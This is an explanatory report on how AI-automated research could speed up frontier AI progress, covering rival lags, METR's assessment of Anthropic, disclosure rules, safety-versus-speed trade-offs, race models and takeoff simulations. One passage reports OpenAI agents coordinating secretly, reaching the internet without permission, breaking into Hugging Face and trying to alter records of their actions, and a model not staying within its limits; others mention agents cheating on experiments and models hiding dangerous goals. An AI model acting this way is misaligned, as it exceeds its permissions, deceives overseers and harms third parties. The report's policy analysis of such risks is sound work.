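Keeping a method secret doesn't necessarily delay rivals by more than a few months. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar results in mathematics and programming, and published its method.

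But the four-month figure compares only models that companies have released. The Indian Express lists three recent Anthropic models that METR examined before their release. The first finished training in July 2026, the second in August or September and the third in September or October, so the first was still unreleased after more than three months. If that is typical, open developers are seven or eight months behind the best models inside the company. Companies also need time to test a model and prepare it for customers, so secrecy isn't the only reason for such a delay.

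The lag also reflects differences in access to chips. Most developers of open models have fewer chips than the leading American companies, so they might trail by some months even if they knew every method. But developers who tune their models to benchmarks can appear closer to the frontier than they are.

The leading closed companies are probably closer to one another. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart with similar performance, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's visible acceleration was catching up with competitors. But release dates are weak evidence of how close the companies are, because a company can hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons. Nobody outside the companies can compare their best internal models on the same date.

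### When a few months become a wide gap

Suppose a rival is always four months behind the leader. If the leader's progress doubles in speed, that gap equals eight months of progress at the old pace, and if it speeds up tenfold, the gap equals more than three years.

The worked examples from the growth equation show how large a gap in software efficiency a four-month lag creates. In the accelerating case, with an *r* of 1.5, the leader's efficiency takes four months to double at first, so the rival starts with half the leader's efficiency. By month 27, the leader's efficiency has grown about 33,000-fold. The rival has reached the leader's level of month 23, which is about 1,000-fold, so the gap is roughly 32-fold. In the fading case, with an *r* of 0.67, the same lag leaves a gap of only about 1.2-fold by month 81.

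The lag might not stay at four months. A rival that learns of an idea immediately may still need three months to train a model that uses it. A rival that has to rediscover the idea must do so with fewer or less capable AI researchers than the leader had, and could fall further behind. The gap would narrow again if the leader's software approached its limits while the others were still improving.

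### How knowledge leaks

Publication is the fastest way for knowledge to spread. For example, companies could adopt the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun without discovering it themselves. When a company publishes a result but not the method, rivals still learn that the result is possible and where to look for the method.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. California does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco company and join another straight away. Trade-secret law stops the researcher from taking code or documents, but it is much harder to stop them from remembering which approaches failed. Knowing this can save the new employer a lot of experiment compute.

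A company can also train its model on a rival's outputs. This can be very cheap, as the small language model DistilBERT showed. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of copying their models this way. The copier gains abilities without learning how the original company produced them, so copying helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake the leader. It also requires access to the model, so a company can prevent copying of its best model by using it only internally.

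Theft can transfer the methods themselves. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI computing systems. A thief who took a model's weights could skip the training run but would still need chips to run the model.

Automation may change which leaks matter most. If AI agents do more of the research, fewer employees will know the details, and a departing researcher may have less to pass on. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that such agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of an agent could also influence how the company builds its next systems.

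Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An attacker could get in through any of them, although one successful attack might not expose everything.

### What outsiders could not see at Anthropic

Before METR's November assessment, the public could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only from released models and the company's own statements. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

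That difference is well within METR's margin of error, but the unreleased models matter more for judging the shape of the trend. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A few extra data points aren't enough to tell whether the pace will keep rising, but they show that the public record can be out of date just when the trend is changing.

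Even after a model is released, outsiders see only part of what its developer can do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies run their own AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That number is a loose guess, but it is a reason to expect the same model to do more inside the company than it does for customers.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 also "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to METR, as quoted by ETV Bharat. METR had read the private version as well.

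The public statement that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two was not clearly false. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and was described there as more likely too high than too low. But because the company's safety threshold is exactly two, "less than two" and "roughly two" leave very different impressions. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

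The assessment also shows how long such information can take to come out. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but published that finding 113 days later, on 5 November. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. METR's own work accounted for 11 weeks of the delay, so a more candid report in August would have informed the public only two or three months sooner.

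During those months, people were already arguing about whether to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, nearly eight weeks before anyone outside could read METR's findings.

Some outsiders had also expected much less acceleration. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi was not surprised, because he thought the companies' public statements and the published trend in automation already pointed to the acceleration. So the public had some warning, but well-informed people interpreted it very differently.

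### The argument over the redactions

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

The missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can learn that METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but not why. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have read it differently. METR concludes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

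Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

His argument is strongest for evidence about what caused a speedup. A rival that learns only that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't learn how to do the same. It could use a breakdown of which kinds of research AI had helped most to decide where to put its own staff and compute. If others could then match Anthropic's pace within months, publishing the breakdown would speed up the whole field.

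The case for redaction is weaker for evidence about the size of the acceleration. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to estimate the acceleration in more detail. Growth rates alone help rivals much less than methods do, although the two can be hard to separate when a number refers to a particular kind of training. Anthropic also had its own interest in what became public, because it was preparing to sell shares within weeks.

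Anthropic would probably have shared less with METR without the right to redact the report. It gave METR internal data that no outside group had seen before, though it refused a small number of requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Thezvi wanted fewer redactions but preferred the redacted report to none.

Earlier redactions had kept less from the public. METR (2025), reviewing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026), reviewing a later sabotage report, counted five redactions, four of which Anthropic had made to protect intellectual property. It judged that disclosing what they hid would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Those reports dealt with whether a model might sabotage its developer's work. Evidence about what makes research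 faster is much closer to a trade secret, so companies may more often have to choose between protecting their secrets and informing the public as AI takes over more of the research.

Governments could receive the evidence without publishing it. Thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Confidential disclosure would answer most of McCandlish's objection if the government could keep the material secure, but the public would then have to trust the government's judgement as well as METR's. Governments also keep secrets. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had refused to publish its AI security framework, despite a request from organisations on the left and the right. It also reports that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British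 government institute for testing.

### What companies have to disclose

Most AI laws focus on products that reach customers, while automated research begins inside the companies. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined American and European rules from 2025 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and found three weaknesses. Some definitions leave it unclear whether the rules cover systems used only inside a company. Companies may assess a system only once, although internal systems keep changing. Regulators also often depend on companies to tell them about systems that nobody else can see.

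California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. The act also protects employees who report certain dangers. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain why as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

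These summaries cover risk and do not have to include any measure of how fast AI is improving. Three months between summaries could also be too long if progress were many times faster than it is today.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Fast reporting helps when something goes visibly wrong, but a company can double its pace of research without any incident.

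The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The main duties apply to models that companies place on the European market. A model that only does research inside an American company may therefore fall outside them until its release, by which time it may already have helped to build its successor.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research AI has automated.

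### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The table sets their main proposals against what the public can see now.

| What companies would report | What it would help to show | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| How research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers | Returns to research effort, and whether experiment compute limits progress | Total research compute for a few companies, without this division |
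| Share of research contributions that AI produces | How far automation has gone | Figures that companies choose to publish, using different methods |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | Whether progress is accelerating | Outside estimates with very wide ranges |
| How companies decide to expand internal use, how they supervise it, and what goes wrong | Whether people still control the research | Voluntary reports, some with redactions |

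Knowing the division of spending would be especially useful, because without it nobody can properly test whether the high historical returns would continue on a fixed stock of chips. Sarma and colleagues identify two other gaps: how much compute companies give to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. The second figure would help distinguish AI that carries out a researcher's plan quickly from AI that makes the plan. They report that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda, but an undisclosed one could.

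Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows how hard it would be to standardise such reports. It has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task with a general instruction and human supervision. By August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

Another company could get a higher score for the same work by dividing it into smaller tasks, since AI can complete more of those without help. Business Today notes that Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures but acknowledges that no standard method exists. A company might also overstate its score when selling shares, or understate it if it expects a regulator to restrict automated research. An auditor could reduce both problems by applying the same definitions at every company and checking a sample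 of the tasks by hand.

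## Safety overhead and pressure from rivals

With better reporting, outsiders would know how fast a company is moving, but the company would still have to decide how much of its lead to give up for safety.

### How each measure slows the loop

A company that tests each new model before letting it do research makes each generation longer. Suppose the tests take four weeks and research stops until they finish. If a generation would otherwise take six months, the tests lengthen it from 26 weeks to 30, and progress is 13% slower. If it would take two months, the tests lengthen it from about nine weeks to 13, and progress is almost a third slower. A fixed delay matters more as generations get shorter. The loss is smaller if the old model keeps doing research during the tests, because the company then loses only the extra research the new model would have done.

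Monitoring mostly takes compute. If a company gives a tenth of its inference compute to models that watch its AI researchers, it can run a tenth fewer researchers. With a λ of 0.6, that makes progress only about 6% slower.

Safety research takes compute and staff. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that a government could require companies to spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The forecasting group expects the safety research to advance capability as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability would. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Under that assumption, a company that cut capability research from half of its compute to a tenth would do that research at about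 45% of its former speed.

Security slows researchers by restricting who can access the code and the models, and it can delay a training run until the protections are ready. But it also makes theft harder, so a company may lose some speed and still keep more of its lead than it would without the security.

A pause stops all work, but it can delay the takeoff by less than its own length if the company keeps receiving chips. In Gan's equations, where compute doubles every six months, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff delays the end by only about five months, because the company resumes with four times as many chips.

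### A hypothetical race

Suppose a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, a figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, and a rival starts four months after the leader. If both work at full speed, the leader finishes in month 18 and the rival in month 22.

If safety overhead slows the leader to 75% of its full speed, it finishes in month 24. The rival catches up in month 16, when each has made 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, and finishes in month 22. To finish no later than the rival, the leader must keep at least 18/22 of its full speed, so it can slow down by at most 18%. With an eight-month lead, it could slow down by up to 31%.

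The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. If this reduced the rival in the example to 90% speed, it would finish in month 24, at the same time as the leader. The group puts the leading country four to eight months ahead but, according to Gan, expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped making progress.

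### Why competition can make teams less careful

In the race above, the leader's caution is fixed in advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) works out how much caution competing teams would choose.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the chance that no disaster follows. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams choose at the same time and can't make agreements.

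Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It prefers that to losing if:

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With an *e* of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. With an *e* of 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety, and the chance falls to 60%.

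Adding teams lowers safety because the top two are then usually closer in capability. If μ is 1, the average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If *e* is also 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Knowing one another's progress can also lead teams to cut safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams. With the same values, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but if it can see a rival just behind, it knows exactly how much it has to cut to stay ahead.

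Competition does less harm when skill matters more than shortcuts. If μ, the importance of skill relative to shortcuts, is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's choose complete safety.

The model overstates the pressure if second place is still worth a lot, or if a safety measure slows a team only slightly. It may understate the danger if teams underestimate the risk, because it assumes they judge it correctly. The result about knowledge is a reason for caution about publishing exactly how far ahead each company is, but not about inspecting companies' safety practices, because inspection can make agreements enforceable and the model leaves out agreements.

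### A limit on risk and a deadline

In Gan's model, the rival is only a deadline and makes no choices. A company divides a growing stock of compute between customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the danger will stay below a ceiling every month and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

People could irreversibly lose control of AI. This risk grows with every month that a capable model operates and with every step up to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of operation without reducing the risk from the steps. Only safety research reduces both sources of risk, and nobody has measured by how much.

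Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. He sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

If the company has a ceiling but no deadline, it can let its dates slip. It slows its capability research and moves the freed compute to safety until it has learned enough. This takes 25 extra months if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, and 52 extra months if it is a quarter as productive.

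If a company splits its compute between capability and safety research in a fixed ratio, it finishes on the same day whether or not the safety research works, but the risk depends on whether it does. If the research achieves nothing, a slower takeoff is more dangerous, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. Gan calculates one such case, in which limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

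Keeping both promises requires a lot of safety work early on. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company has to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

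His solution is for the company to spend up to a year on safety research alone and then develop at the original speed. The company's compute quadruples in that year, so capability research that would have needed half of its compute before needs only an eighth afterward. The table compares policies at the productivity Gan assumes.

| Policy | Months with all compute on safety | Split afterwards: capability / safety / customers | Chance of catastrophe | Value of customer services lost over five years |
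|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 50% / 5% / 45% | 75% | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare compute on safety | 12 | 12.5% / 87.5% / 0% | 2% | 13% |
| A year of learning, then the usual safety share | 12 | 12.5% / 5% / 82.5% | 9%, and breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |
| Cheapest of these policies that keeps both promises | 7.5 | 21% / 40% / 39% | 8% | 4.1% |

These figures are illustrative because the inputs are one group's judgments. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median probability of similar outcomes at only 5% to 10%. He also assumes that compute keeps doubling under every policy, but a company that served no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth.

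The model depends most on whether early safety research still protects later models. If half of the knowledge became useless as capability rose, the year of learning would no longer be enough at the productivity that Gan assumes, and it might be better to slow down later. The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown because smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company's research compute goes to safety. An immediate start is best under his main assumptions. If half of the knowledge is lost and safety research also becomes three times as productive along the way, month 9 is the best start, but the gain over an immediate start is only about three percentage points.

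### What companies stopped in 2026

In 2026, companies held back work several times, and some of the longest delays affected only the release of a model. The August entries for OpenAI come from its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release. Anthropic described its paused training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The length of the Mythos delay comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article by Tech Trenches.

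| Time in 2026 | Company | Work stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier practice environments for training, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training |
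| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| October | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

A company that delays a release loses revenue and some of its public lead, but it can keep using the model for its own research. A training pause, however, slows the loop. OpenAI's two weeks were short compared with the three months a large training run can take, while Anthropic's six weeks would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

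The companies acted partly because their own systems had misbehaved. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take hacking tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter records of their actions. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

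In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* count this among the company's departures from its safety mission.

The change is close to what *Racing to the Precipice* predicts, because the leader in that model is only as careful as its lead allows. The change also makes the commitment hard to apply, because a company doesn't know exactly how far its rivals have got internally and has an interest in believing that they are close.

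### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that matter now. Current models do show them, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

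Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Infobae also points out that letting others check the work does not slow it down.

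OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The loop would then keep running while outsiders saw less of it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

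Critics also questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting a company set the pace when it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called for a law. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and govern the overall pace. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

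The speed limit is a waiting period between training a model and using it for research on future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days if the new model advances the frontier, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project had suggested about nine months.

The table uses the growth equation to estimate roughly how much slower progress would be with the older model during such waits, depending on how quickly software was improving. It assumes that AI does all the research and that λ is 0.6.

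| Waiting period | Software efficiency doubles every four months | Software efficiency doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% slower | 17% slower |
| 60 days | 19% slower | 56% slower |
| 90 days | 26% slower | 71% slower |
| Nine months | 61% slower | 98% slower |

These are the initial effects. The loss would shrink once progress slowed, because the older model would be less out of date. A fixed wait is still useful because it slows progress only a little in a slow takeoff but a lot in a fast one. It also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth in finite time.

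By early December, nobody had publicly matched Anthropic's delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases show that a competitor was not waiting, but not that Google's research had overtaken Anthropic's.

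Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic's new products kept arriving on schedule, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement (though index funds had to buy them that day). Outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check when the new run begins. But Anthropic had warned investors in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei said the Mythos delay lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

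### When safety work saves time

Companies also lose time when they do too little about safety, though so far every safety measure has been counted as a loss of speed. OpenAI's two-week pause took up about 4% of a year, so a safeguard that prevented one such pause a year would have saved time overall if it slowed the affected work by less than that. It would also have prevented harm to other companies, which this calculation doesn't include.

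Researchers also can't use agents they can't trust. An agent that cheats on an experiment can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks, and a person who has to check every result loses much of the time the agent saved. Better alignment and monitoring can therefore raise uplift. This supports the claim in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. But this argument applies mainly to failures a company notices. A model that does excellent research while hiding a dangerous goal would give the company no commercial reason to slow down.

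AI can speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems working alone found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts did. This is evidence that automation can help when solutions can be clearly scored, but it may be much harder to score methods for telling whether a very capable model is hiding something.

Faster safety research shortens the delay needed to reach a given level of protection. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the minimum delay from about 17 months to less than nine. But the same AI systems speed up capability research. If both kinds of research become ten times as fast, a company reaches dangerous capabilities in a tenth of the time, having done no more safety research than it would have without the speedup. Automation improves safety only if it speeds up safety research more than capability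 research, or if companies give safety research a larger share of the work.

Some protections also take longer to deploy than software. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which people have to manufacture and distribute even if AI designs them quickly. They also warn that people who are less involved in research may lose the expertise they need to notice problems.

### Whether agreements can remove the cost

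A careful leader that slows down alone may let a less careful developer finish first. This would make the outcome worse if the leader's extra safety work helped only its own models. Slowing down would do less harm if the leader published its safety methods and the rival used them, but a rival under pressure may not take the time to apply them.

If an agreement slows both companies in the hypothetical race to 75% speed, the leader still finishes first, in month 24 instead of month 18. The rival finishes in month 28 instead of month 21.

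The agreement has to withstand cheating. If the rival secretly works at full speed, it catches up in month 16, so the leader is still slightly ahead if inspectors discover the cheating within a year. Under a complete halt, the same cheating would erase a four-month lead in four months. A moderate slowdown is therefore easier to enforce than a total stop, although it gives less time for safety work.

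In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause would require the leading companies to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that it would also require agreed thresholds and someone with the authority to declare them crossed, and that none of this existed. Embedded evaluators supply part of what was missing. Companies might also need an exemption from competition law to agree on a common pace.

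Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute and distinguish training from serving customers. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, and Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on that distinction. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so that a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would share the gains with its competitors. The group would start by requiring 5% of compute for safety research and raise the requirement only if the work improved safety. Publication might make the research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their most secret methods.

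Governments can require what companies won't agree to, but that gives officials a lot of power. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favour. The AI Futures Project accepts a related objection, that a government could use limits based on risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed limit on compute is harder to misuse because it applies equally to everyone.

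An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. In the hypothetical 18-month takeoff, American companies with that lead could work 25% to 40% slower and still finish no later than a Chinese rival working at full speed. A larger slowdown would need China's agreement, a longer lead or a way to slow Chinese companies.

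## Simulations and expert forecasts that combine the factors

The 18-month takeoff in the hypothetical race was an assumption. To estimate how long a takeoff would last, forecasters have to combine factors that affect one another. For instance, a large increase in research labour uses up the easier ideas sooner, and it achieves less if the company can't run more experiments.

A simulation works out what a set of assumptions about all these factors implies. The modeler gives each uncertain quantity a range, draws many combinations from the ranges and counts how many produce a fast takeoff. The resulting percentages are only as reliable as the ranges, but the modeler can vary one quantity at a time to see which affects the result most.

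### Software progress after full automation

Davidson and Houlden simulated a software-driven intelligence explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. From then on, compute stays fixed and nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal problems. The simulation has three main inputs.

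The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves right after the switch than it did from 2020 to 2024. In one survey, five researchers guessed that this much labour would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of five. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so they convert that average to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the five researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple growth formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

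For the returns to research, they use an *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 with adjustments like Eth and Davidson's, and then cut it to 1.2 because compute is fixed and returns should fall as software improves. They set the size of most of these adjustments by judgement.

The distance to the limits of software is how much software can still improve after the switch. Their range is a million-fold to 10^16-fold. Effective compute, which combines the growth of training compute with better software, has recently risen about tenfold a year, so the range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

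| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and advise readers not to trust the exact numbers. If compute stays fixed, software has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year.

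With every input at its middle value, their equations give a little over four years of progress in the first year. The next table shows roughly how that figure changes when only one input changes.

| Input | Lower value | Progress in the first year | Higher value | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.6 | 1.5 years | 2.4 | 10 years |
| Initial speed-up | 4-fold | 2.4 years | 16-fold | 5.7 years |
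| Distance to the limits | 6 years | 3.3 years | 16 years | 5.1 years |

Halving or doubling *r* has a much larger effect than halving or doubling the initial speed-up. The distance to the limits matters little at the middle value of *r*. But when *r* is 2.4, software comes close to its assumed limit within the year, so a more distant limit would allow far more progress.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results, because they assumed that a company would shorten its training runs whenever progress sped up. They set no minimum generation time, so this is a weak test of Ord's objection. The other variant starts from current AI and lets the speed-up build over five years. It gives a 59% chance of fitting three years of progress into one and a 32% chance of fitting in ten, mainly because it starts with a higher *r*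 and further from the limits.

### Guesses in a formal model

Critics objected that the equations and probability distributions could lead readers to mistake guesses for measurements. Davidson and Houlden suggest, for example, that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient as in people. One critic asked why the upper figure was not 3,000 or 3 million, since nothing in the paper rules those out.

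Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper explains where the inputs come from. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see what follows. He agreed that the limits were especially speculative and that casual readers could overestimate the evidence, and he removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim. When he reran the simulation with an upper limit a million times higher, the chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points.

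The reply is a good defence of using a model, since an informal forecast would rest on the same guesses without stating them. But the critics are right that the 18% only summarises what two people believed in 2025. A modest change to one guess raises it by more than half.

### Models that include hardware and earlier stages

In 2023, Davidson published a wider simulation through the funder Open Philanthropy. It models rising human investment in AI and the growing share of research that AI does. Epoch AI later built a similar model called GATE.

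According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both models start with an estimate, based on the human brain, of how much training compute it would take to build AI that can do all cognitive work. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. The length of the takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years. If automation doubled that growth rate on average, the takeoff would last two years.

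The 2023 model, run with Davidson's own settings, predicted that such AI would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with updated data. GATE's median settings give 2034. These are arrival dates, so they do not directly show how fast the takeoff would be.

The AI Futures Project's model divides the takeoff into stages, starting with an automated coder, an AI system so good that a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it. Research then speeds up, but experiment compute increasingly limits the gain from faster coding. Further acceleration depends on "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this too, the company no longer needs human researchers.

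In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Otherwise, the takeoff can stall until the company gets more compute.

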